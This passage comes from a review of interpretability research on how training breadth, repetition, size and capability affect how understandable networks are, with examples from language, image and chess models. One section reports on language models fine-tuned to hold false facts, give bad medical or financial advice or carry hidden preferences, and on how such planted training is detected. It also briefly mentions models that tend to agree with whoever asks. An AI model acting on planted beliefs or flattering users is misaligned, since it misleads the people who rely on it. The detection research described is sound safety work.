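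None of this tests the breadth explanation, because a network trained on 100,000 levels of CoinRun still plays only one game. Broader training would add games that each need features the others don't. Training on 16 games with 100 levels each would be broad but repetitive, whereas training on 100,000 levels of CoinRun is narrow but varied. A network that reads only chest X-rays could likewise learn from one hospital's scanner or from hundreds of scanners. The diversity hypothesis predicts that a specialist trained on varied data will be easier to understand than one trained on repetitive data, but it doesn't predict whether a specialist will be easier to understand than a generalist.

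### Repeated text and the loss of a simple mechanism

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a small set of levels is a small set of documents repeated many times in training. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 90% of those tokens came from text that appeared only once, and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times, such as 0.1% of the data shown 100 times.

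That example was close to the worst case for a model with 800 million parameters, which predicted new text about as well as a model half its size. Far fewer or far more repetitions did less damage. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that text seen only a few times is too much to memorise, while a tiny amount of text seen thousands of times takes little capacity to memorise. Between these extremes, the model can memorise the repeated text, but doing so uses much of its capacity.

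They give a rough calculation of why training would push a model to do this. A model with 800 million parameters has an average error of about 2.0 per token, one with 400 million has about 2.2, and a perfectly memorised token has an error of 0. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data and gets as bad as the smaller model on the rest, its average error is

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98,$$

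which is slightly better than 2.0. So training rewards the trade, even though the model gets worse at everything new.

The damage was especially severe in induction heads, one of the mechanisms that researchers understand best. An induction head is an attention head that works with a head in an earlier layer to continue repeated patterns. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated, at the most harmful number of repetitions, models predicted ordinary text as well as models at most 1.15 times smaller, but copied only as well as models 3 times smaller. On a direct measure of how well heads find earlier occurrences, they performed like models about 1.5 times smaller on average.

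This was visible word by word in models with one or two layers. The last three times the name "Potters" appears in the test paragraph, a one-layer model trained on unique text gave the correct ending a probability above 97% after "Pot", while a model trained with repeated data gave it less than 4%. In a two-layer model, a head that memorises which token tends to follow a particular pair seemed to have entirely replaced the induction head.

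This supports the overfitting mechanism behind the diversity hypothesis, since repetition weakened a general rule that a person can state in a sentence and strengthened memorisation, which has no such rule. But the experiments measured performance and didn't test whether people could explain the models. They also varied only repetition and kept the mix of sources the same.

These experiments do show that the amount of variety a model needs depends on its size. When the repeated tenth of the data appeared 122 times, models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were hardly affected, whereas larger ones fell increasingly behind. With 1,220 repetitions, models with 10 to 100 million parameters did worst, performing like models about half their size, and models with a billion parameters had partly recovered. The CoinRun team wondered whether a big enough network might form readable features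 even without varied data. The largest models' partial recovery is consistent with that idea, but it was measured in prediction error, which is little evidence about features.

### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

If narrow training made networks easy to understand, networks trained on one simple kind of arithmetic would be the easiest. One example is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 in this way. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can run the network on all of them.

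Earlier work, led by Neel Nanda, had found that such a network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score of a possible answer $c$ is

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

They found that many networks use a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of this line is the same for every pair of numbers with the same sum. The network then works out which line the midpoint is on, as if finding a slice of pizza. The score becomes

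$$\left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor depends on the difference between the two numbers, which makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart. If $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, the factor is close to zero, and the network can hardly distinguish the slices. In a network that used the pizza algorithm, the second formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network compensated by using several circles with different spacings. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with its three main circles.

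The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, which lets a transformer multiply the inputs together. Networks usually learned the clock algorithm when attention was strong and the pizza algorithm when it was weak. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left most of these for future work, so some networks trained on this simple task remained unexplained.

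Zhong and colleagues ran every input through one layer of the pizza network and checked the outputs, which showed that the layer doubles an angle. This complete check was possible because the network's task is narrow, and it would be impossible for a language model. But it left unexplained how the layer doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the check treats the layer as a black box, and sets out to explain how the layer does the doubling.

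Whether these networks use different algorithms depends on how much detail a description includes. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same general method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory for finding a number from its remainders. Each remainder narrows down the candidates. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

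Each group of neurons in the networks tracks one spacing around the circle and responds to a set of candidate answers that are close together at that spacing. The right answer is the one that all the groups respond to. Because 59 is prime, the networks have no exact remainders to use, so the sets are only approximate. After McCracken and colleagues rescaled the neurons to a common spacing, neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and plain multi-layer perceptrons looked the same.

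They also proved that the number of spacings a network needs grows slowly with the size of the problem. Their formula shows that if a network adding with 59 numbers picks its spacings at random, 4 are enough to give it at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. With 5,900 numbers, 100 times as many, 8 are enough.

The number of features to explain also depended on the network's design, and larger networks unexpectedly had fewer. The simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, learn every possible spacing (29 for a modulus of 59). McCracken and colleagues found that adding layers or a learned representation made networks use far fewer spacings.

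If McCracken and colleagues are right, one explanation covers much of what looked like several rival algorithms. But earlier attempts at a single explanation have gone wrong. One generalised the clock algorithm to other tasks with a similar mathematical structure, and later researchers found that networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a list, work differently. Researchers needed several years and a series of partly conflicting papers to get this far with networks that only add.

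### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used even smaller tasks to test whether a network's behaviour has only one correct explanation. They trained multi-layer perceptrons to compute logic gates, which turn two true-or-false inputs into one output. The networks were small enough to search for every explanation that passes the tests researchers normally use.

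They searched in two ways. Starting with the circuit, they found every part of the network that computes the gate correctly on its own, then every way of labelling the neurons in that part as simpler logic gates that match their activations. Starting with the algorithm, they took a formula for the gate and looked for neurons that act as its intermediate steps, checking that changing those neurons changes the output as the formula predicts.

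One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, was trained on XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. A search of this network found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 labellings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Another search started from two formulas and found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including matches for both formulas.

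These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of a single circuit. Two of them differ only in whether the output neuron computes "not A" or "B and not A", where A and B are the two neurons that feed it. These rules give different outputs only when A and B are both off, which never happens in that circuit. Many of the explanations could be different wordings of the same computation. Others use different neurons or intermediate steps, and the standard tests can't distinguish between them.

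As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, raising the number of connections from 10 to 40, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. None of the networks had exactly one explanation by the circuit-first method. The counts are too low because the circuit search skipped the larger circuits. Size therefore makes a network harder to understand in a way that total work, difficulty per part and unexplained remainder don't measure. A researcher can find a short, clear and complete account of a bigger network, but has less reason to think it is the right one than with a smaller network.

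Varying the data gave mixed results. Méloux and colleagues trained 100 networks on a single gate but made some of the four possible inputs much more common than others. They measured the variety of the training data by its entropy, which is 2 bits when all four inputs are equally common and lower when they are not. Entropy ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 bits across the networks.

| What they counted | Change for each extra bit of entropy | $p$-value |
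|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute the gate | −326 | 0.001 |
| Labellings per circuit | +1,235 | 0.029 |
| All circuit-first explanations | −174,000 | 0.018 |
| Formulas that match the network | −0.21 | 0.857 |
| All formula-first explanations | −0.17 | 0.974 |

More varied data therefore left fewer circuits to choose between, though each circuit had more possible labellings, and the formula-first search showed no clear effect. The sizes of the changes are only rough, since the fitted line for circuits starts at 556 and falls by 326 per bit, which would give a negative number of circuits at 2 bits. The drop in circuits agrees with the diversity hypothesis if having fewer rival explanations counts as being easier to interpret.

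Méloux and colleagues also trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once, keeping the hidden layers at three neurons each. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four tasks, then showed no clear change. The researchers had expected that a network trained on more tasks would use its neurons more efficiently and perhaps use fewer of them for each task. By this measure, breadth made the networks easier to understand, but all six gates share the same two inputs, so the tasks were far less varied than, say, tax law and French poetry. The count also doesn't measure whether each neuron became harder to describe, which is what the superposition theory predicts.

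Larger networks have the same problem. The team trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They also found several valid explanations in untrained networks that computed a gate by chance, a result similar to the high scores that Heap and colleagues got from random transformers.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Developers rarely train a large language model on a single subject from the start. More often, they take a general model and train it further on narrow data, which is called fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model is the same size as the general model and keeps most of its breadth, but it also learns something specific to the narrow data.

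Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Researchers had trained them to believe false facts, give bad medical or financial advice, play a game with a secret word, or love cats. The cat model was fine-tuned only on number sequences generated by another model that loved cats.

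To find out what a model had trained on, the team ran it and the original model on 10,000 unrelated pieces of web text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They used the trained model itself to translate the average difference into words, and also added the difference to that model's activations while it wrote. For the cat model, the translation gave words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference made the model put cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

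To see how much this revealed, they gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of each model's training. It identified the general purpose of 91% of the models when it had the results and could ask the models up to five questions, but only 39% when it could ask up to 50 questions without the results. It worked out much of the detail for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

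The traces seem to be another form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset is about the same thing, so a model can reduce its error by leaning towards that subject whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues replaced this component of the activations with the original model's, the fine-tuned models got worse on their narrow data. Two of the three they tested also got better on ordinary text. (The third had changed so much that almost any such replacement hurt it.)

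Broader training data left much weaker traces. Models that developers had fine-tuned for general conversation had faint traces or none. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the narrow data, even a tenth as much reduced the traces substantially, and with equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the training. Szablewski and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent difference when they added an equal amount of unrelated material to the training data for their planted behaviours. The two studies used different tools, and Szablewski and colleagues also adjusted their models until they showed the behaviour about equally often. In Minder and colleagues' mixing experiment, some models, most clearly the smallest Llama model, also absorbed the false facts less well, so the traces may have faded partly because the models had learned less.

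This result is compatible with CoinRun, where narrower data made a network harder to read, because the researchers were asking different questions. The CoinRun team wanted to know how a network plays, which has no simple answer if the network has memorised its levels. Minder and colleagues wanted to know what a model had trained on, which can be detected on every input if the model has overfitted to one subject. Knowing that a model has a strong leaning towards cakes doesn't explain how it writes a recipe. Narrowly fine-tuned models also make interpretability tools look more effective than they are, and Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when researchers train them.

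### Narrowing the tool instead of the model

A hospital that uses a general model may care only about its medical answers. It can leave the model unchanged and describe it with an SAE trained only on medical text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained such SAEs on one layer of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical exam and research questions. They compared these with general-purpose SAEs of the same size from Gemma Scope, a collection Google had released earlier for those models.

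The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variation in the activations, and the model's predictions worsened less when the reconstructions replaced the original activations. A linear function of the activations could predict more of the general SAEs' error than of the medical SAEs' error. This suggests that the general SAEs missed features they could have represented with more room, whereas what the medical SAEs missed was harder to capture with any dictionary of this kind.

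A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and general text fills most of them with common patterns. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but a dictionary with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. In the medical SAEs, features responded to glandular fever, hair cells in the ear and fractures of the femur. The features that O'Neill and colleagues list from a general SAE responded to the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

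Explanation scores don't capture this advantage well, because a feature for the word "often" can score well and still be of no use to a doctor. The published examples from both kinds of SAE average about 0.95 out of 1. Those examples are hand-picked, and O'Neill and colleagues report better automated scores for the medical SAEs overall, but the main gain was in which features the dictionary contained.

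This experiment varies the tool's training data but uses the same broad network as the subject model in both cases, so it gives no evidence about whether a medical model would be easier to understand than a general one. It does weaken the practical case for specialist models, because someone who needs to check only one kind of answer may be able to reduce the total work without shrinking the model. But training a dictionary only on medical text does nothing to make it include features for anything else. If the general model's medical advice sometimes depends on something from outside medicine, such as a tendency to agree with whoever is asking, a medical dictionary might miss it.

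### One domain against many

None of these experiments compares how well people can understand networks of the same size trained on one domain and on many. The networks with one to six logic gates come closest, but they have only a handful of neurons and their tasks are nearly identical. Hernandez and colleagues trained some transformers on general text and others on Python code alone, but they compared how repetition affected the models' predictions and didn't compare how readable the models were.

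Such a comparison would have to account for the likely gap in capability between a specialist and a generalist. Giving a Python specialist and a generalist the same amount of Python might close the gap, but the generalist would then train for longer overall. A researcher should therefore run the comparison twice, once with equal amounts of Python and once with equal total training. Both models should also be tested on the same Python text, with SAEs trained on that text, because SAEs trained on broader data would favour the specialist for the reason that O'Neill and colleagues found.

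Repetition in the training data is the most likely cause of a misleading answer. There is far less text about one subject than about all of them, so a large specialist may see the same documents many times, as the CoinRun networks did with 100 levels. That repetition could make the specialist harder to understand than the generalist, even if breadth by itself makes networks harder to understand. The specialist would need enough different text to avoid memorising it, and the results of Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this amount changes with model size.

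## Human tests of units in image models

Most of the readability scores in the experiments above were assigned by language models or by researchers who knew the experiment's purpose. Outsiders can judge units in image models, because anyone can look at the pictures that activate a unit and try to see what they have in common. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) paid more than 1,900 people online to do this for units from nine networks.

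### Which picture activates the unit more?

Each question is about one unit, usually a channel that scans the whole picture for some pattern. The participant sees nine images that activate the unit very strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very weakly on the other. Two new images appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that fits the strongly activating group, without having to describe the unit. The choice is easy if all nine strong images and one of the new images contain feathers, but the participant can only guess if the strong images show unrelated things such as a bus, a lizard and a cake. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%.

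The team chose 84 units at random from each network and had about 30 people judge each one. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units and kept 76,000 after removing those from people who rushed, failed obvious questions or took part twice. They also ran a second version with synthetic example images, made by adjusting random noise until it strongly activated the unit.

Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as how much better people predict a model's behaviour with it than without it. A participant with no example images could only guess, with an expected score of 50%, so a score of 80% means the examples added 30 percentage points. Someone who knew the answer to 60% of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score.

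### About 80% for every network

The smallest network was GoogLeNet, from 2014, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most of the networks learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, but two learned from 400 million web images using CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images to their captions. These two had counterparts of the same design trained on ImageNet.

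There were two reasons to expect larger networks to do better. In a network with more units, the units have less need to share features, and earlier work had found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

Every network scored near 80% with real photographs, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Scores did not improve with a larger model, a larger dataset, a newer architecture or a different training scheme. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (which reads an image as a grid of patches), did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, scores were lower and seemed to fall as networks became more accurate. A ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes to its input did better with these images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still more helpful.

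This agrees with the size explanation's prediction that parts don't get harder to understand as a network grows. It fits poorly with the breadth explanation, because superposition theory predicts that broader data has its clearest effect on single units, and CLIP's 400 million captioned web images cover far more than ImageNet's 1,000 categories. However, CLIP is also trained to do a different task, so this comparison doesn't isolate breadth. In the CLIP networks, later layers were clearly more readable than early ones, while most of the other networks showed no substantial trend with depth.

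The study could easily have missed small effects. It was designed to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, which the researchers considered the smallest that would matter in practice. If CLIP training made units 4 points harder to read, testing 84 units per network would probably not be enough to show it.

### A slightly harder version

The 80% figure comes from the easiest possible questions. For each unit, the example images and the strongly activating new image all came from the roughly 200 training images, out of more than a million, that activated it most. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart with new images that activated the units less strongly. They first took these images from the 99th percentile of activation, which is still high, but about 12,000 images activate the unit more.

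Scores dropped steeply even at this step, falling close to chance with synthetic examples, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder ones. So people who can recognise what a unit responds to most strongly often can't predict what it does on more ordinary images.

The harder questions would be unfair if a unit's strongest and moderate activations reflected different behaviours. The team looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers smoothly. This suggests the drop in performance is real, but it doesn't rule out superposition. A unit that responds strongly to feathers and moderately to fences, wicker and corduroy could also have a smooth distribution, and people who had seen only the feathers would fail on questions about the others.

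### Counting units that match a named concept

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the last network in Olah's trend towards clearer units, one step after AlexNet. The human test didn't include AlexNet, so it didn't measure whether units became clearer between the two. But it shows that the trend stopped at GoogLeNet, at least for single units, although many later networks are far more accurate.

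Another method covers both networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with concepts that people had already labelled in pictures. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, extended the comparison to more networks. Their image collection covers about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes, and most of its labels mark the exact pixels. For each unit $k$, they found the image regions $M_k$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions $L_c$ labelled with concept $c$:

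$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

This value is 1 if the two sets of regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the value was above 0.04. This threshold is loose, but Zhou and colleagues report that other thresholds did not change the ranking of networks. A network's score was the number of different concepts detected by its units, usually those in the last convolutional layer.

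ResNet scored highest, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This supports Olah's impression that GoogLeNet is clearer than AlexNet. Parameter count doesn't explain the order, because ResNet-152 and AlexNet both have about 60 million parameters, and VGG-16, which ranked in the middle, has about 138 million. Zhou and colleagues think depth is the reason, because deeper networks can represent more complex things.

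The human test put GoogLeNet level with or above later networks, including a ResNet, but Network Dissection put it below ResNet. The human test measures how readable a typical unit is, whereas Network Dissection counts how many different concepts have a unit of their own, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. The last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels, compared with 256 in AlexNet's. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG ranked first. They preferred the raw count because it shows how many concepts a network covers, but the ratio is closer to a measure of difficulty per part.

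Network Dissection is more informative when the network's ability stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues changed AlexNet in several ways that hardly affected its accuracy at recognising scenes:

| Change | Accuracy | Different concepts matched by units |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the activations of the last convolutional layer at random | 51.7%, against 51.9% without rotation (later layers retrained in both) | 80% fewer |
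| Widen that layer from 256 to 768 units | Within about 0.5 points | Many more |
| Widen it again, to 1,024 or 2,048 units | Not given | No significant further gain |
| Add batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training | 50.5%, against 50.0% | Significantly fewer |

Rotation replaces each unit with a random mixture of all 256. The next layer can undo this exactly, so the rotated network can compute the same function as the original. Both networks have the same size, training data and ability, but the rotated one has far fewer units that match a concept. Whether single units are readable therefore depends partly on whether the network's features line up with its units, which none of the three explanations addresses. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes units less readable because it lets training drift towards rotated versions of the same representation.

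The widening results fit the account of superposition in which a wider layer represents more features until there are no more useful ones to represent. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that only a limited number of separate concepts help with recognising scenes. Alternatively, they suggest, AlexNet can't separate more concepts.

Networks trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene also matched more concepts than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object. A kitchen contains a stove, a sink and cupboards, so detecting these helps a network recognise kitchens. The number of categories seems to matter less than what a network has to detect to do the task. The CoinRun team similarly suspected that variety in a game matters less when the network doesn't have to handle it.

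Network Dissection, like other measures based on labels, does not count concepts missing from its list. Outside raters also agreed with fewer of its labels (71%) than of those people had written (91%) for readable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Running the human test on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take an estimated 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*) automated the test using DreamSim, a program tuned to match people's judgements of how similar two images are.

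For each new image $q$, the method computes its average similarity to the strongly activating examples $E^+$ and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones $E^-$. If $\Delta_+$ is this difference for the strong new image and $\Delta_-$ for the weak one, the probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how confident the method is. The machine score is the average of $p$ over 20 questions. The team adjusted only $\alpha$, using 5% of the units that people had judged.

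The machine scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. Noise in the human data would limit the second figure to about 0.82 even for a perfect measure. The team then scored untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each, and recruited 236 new participants. The participants did much better on the units the program had rated easy than on random units, and worse on the ones it had rated hard.

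The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks for their preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The earlier study with people had found no such trend for photographs, but it tested nine networks, so a correlation had to reach about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. Most of the 835 networks also differ by less than the 10 points that study was planned to detect.

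The decline varies across units. The most readable units scored about 0.95 in every network, while some of the networks with the most uneven scores had a separate cluster of units barely above chance. A network that averages 0.82 might therefore have mostly easy-to-read units and a minority that are very hard to read.

Accuracy and size usually rise together in such a collection, so the correlation can't show which is responsible. The preprint tests capability better by scoring the units of a single ResNet-50 after each of 100 passes through ImageNet, with size and data fixed while accuracy improved. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass and then fell steadily for the rest of training, so the units became harder to read as the network got better.

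This contradicts the rising part of Olah's curve, and the decline began too early to be caused by concepts beyond human understanding. But the untrained network already scored well above chance, the same warning sign that Heap and colleagues found in language models. A unit that responds to something as simple as a patch of green can score very well. Later in training, a unit may learn to respond to dogs in any pose or light, and the images that activate it may look less alike even though "dog" is an easy idea. The team checked the program against people on fully trained networks, not on the intermediate ones.

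The results for layers were more encouraging for large networks. After a dip near the start, scores in most types of layer rose with depth until the last tenth of the network, whereas explanation scores for GPT-2's neurons fell with depth. Wider layers also scored higher than narrower ones of the same type in the same network, and the team suggests widening layers to make networks more readable. The evidence on width is weak because each correlation is based on five group averages and wider layers are often deeper in the network. Among the original nine networks, Wide ResNet-50 ranked below the ordinary ResNet-50. The effect of CLIP data was also inconsistent. The CLIP ResNet-50 ranked above the ImageNet version, but the CLIP vision transformer ranked below its ImageNet version.

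### Do networks group images as people do?

A network could have units that are hard to interpret and still organise the world much as people do. This matters for the capability explanation, which concerns the gap between a network's concepts and ours. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) measured this gap with an odd-one-out task. For each of 1.46 million responses, a person looked at three pictures, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picked the one least like the others. A network's odd one out is the image that remains after the two with the most similar activations are paired. Random choice would match people a third of the time, and the best possible score is about 67% because people disagree about ambiguous cases.

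Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately hardly agreed with people any more than the others did, with a correlation of 0.099 between accuracy and agreement. When Muttenthaler and colleagues varied the architecture but kept the training objective the same, agreement changed little, although accuracy differed considerably. Changing the objective while keeping the architecture the same had a substantial effect. Networks that had learned from captions, or from image collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, agreed with people substantially more.

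On the odd-one-out measure, broader training data brought networks closer to human concepts, while size made almost no difference. Breadth could still make individual units harder to read without lowering this score, which depends only on the angles between activation vectors. Rotation preserves those angles, so the random rotation that removed 80% of AlexNet's matched concepts would not change its odd-one-out score.

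Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how networks weight the information in their activations. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a linear transformation of each network's activations to match people's choices, and it also improved agreement on new images and on two other sets of human judgements. Information about food and animals was easy to recover from the activations, although the networks' original similarity measure weighted food differently than people do. Sports and royalty were harder to recover, especially in networks trained on ImageNet.

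*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) reached a different conclusion about size. It tested how well 86 representations predicted people's choices as they learned two new tasks. Predictions tended to be better for larger models and for activations that vary in relatively few independent directions, and they also differed with the training regime. Both results may be right, because learning over many trials is a different task from picking the odd one out. However, the study used existing networks, so the larger ones may have had more or better training data. Muttenthaler and colleagues made tighter comparisons, so their result on size is more convincing for similarity judgements.

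### What a test of single units can measure

The human test measures only how hard individual units are to understand. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues state that they assume a network stores each feature in its own unit. If it instead stores features as directions spread over many units, a low score may only mean that the researcher tested the wrong directions. The test also doesn't show how units work together, so a network with perfectly readable units could still combine them in a circuit that nobody can follow.

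Researchers could apply the test to features instead of units. The preprint notes that the machine score works for any direction in a network's activations, which would include SAE features. Recent methods for scoring features mostly rely on machines, partly because of cost. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the newer of the two main systems costs about 150 times less than the method of Bills and colleagues. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear a unit's example images are and whether they mix several meanings, and checks those measures against people's judgements in user studies. To find out whether SAE features stay readable as image models grow, researchers could run the two-image test, including the harder questions, on matched dictionaries for small and large networks.

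Even then, the test would have trouble detecting concepts that people lack. A program that only compares how alike images look reproduces the human scores almost perfectly, so participants may be doing much the same. A unit that responded to a real but unfamiliar property would score well if its images looked alike, even if nobody could say why the property mattered. If they looked unrelated, it would score as badly as a unit that mixes several familiar features.

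ImageNet classifiers are also a poor place to look for such concepts. By some measures the best of them now outperform the best individual people, but people invented the categories and labelled the images. A network that tells terrier breeds apart better than most people can, for example, is using distinctions that dog breeders already know.

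## Networks that play games better than people

Chess programs are a better place than image classifiers to look for concepts that people lack. A chess network has one narrow task, so broad training data can't be the reason it is hard to understand. Some of the strongest chess networks learned from their own games, without human labels or examples. Players have also spent centuries naming the ideas in chess, so researchers have a long list of human concepts to compare a network with. If capability makes networks hard to understand, a chess network should become harder to explain around when it overtakes the best players.

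That point is difficult to locate, because the programs that beat everyone usually have two parts. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses the network to explore many continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero is superhuman when the two work together. Most interpretability research looks only at the network, which supplies something like a strong player's intuition.

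### Which human concepts AlphaZero learned

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to find which human concepts AlphaZero represents. They trained a 20-layer AlphaZero network for a million steps and saved copies along the way. They then trained probes to read chess concepts from the 16,384 activations in each layer of each copy. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose designers wrote formulas for things such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team added another 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

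The team trained the probes on positions from human games, with a penalty that kept them from using many activations at once. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. As controls, the team also trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

Probes recovered many of the concepts, including some complex ones. Stockfish's overall judgement of a position was very hard to read from the network before 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probes scored above 0.75 on it after ten layers, and their accuracy levelled off at around 128,000 steps. Many other concepts followed a similar pattern. The probes also got better from layer to layer at detecting whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network works out the opponent's moves as well as its own. A second training run gave much the same results.

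In well-trained networks, probes detect threats and differences in material (the pieces each side has left) best in an early layer and much less well in later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may keep storing it in a form that a simple probe can't read. Someone who inspected only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent these concepts.

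Some concepts were hard to recover anywhere in the network. Many of these concerned pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may still use these concepts, because a probe limited to a few activations is at a disadvantage when there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

The probes' largest disagreements with Stockfish were more informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's evaluation. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out to the end before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. The mismatch came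 from this difference between the two programs, which a person can easily understand, rather than from a gap in the probe.

### What changed as AlphaZero got stronger

The copies saved during training show how readable one network was at different strengths, while its size and task stayed the same. Strength is measured in Elo ratings, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. McGrath and colleagues estimated that AlphaZero gained about 350 points between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, and another 120 to 150 by 128,000 steps. Over this period human concepts became easier to read from the network, which fits the part of Olah's curve that rises towards human level.

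A person could also describe the improvement in ordinary chess terms. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, looked at 100 games from each of three matches between weaker and stronger versions, without having seen the team's measurements. He concluded that the version trained for 32,000 steps beat the one trained for 16,000 because it valued pieces better, and that later versions were better at judging king safety and attacks. His conclusions matched the measurements, in which material began to predict the network's evaluations at 16,000 steps, and king safety and mobility at 32,000. The network's piece values also ended up close to those in chess textbooks.

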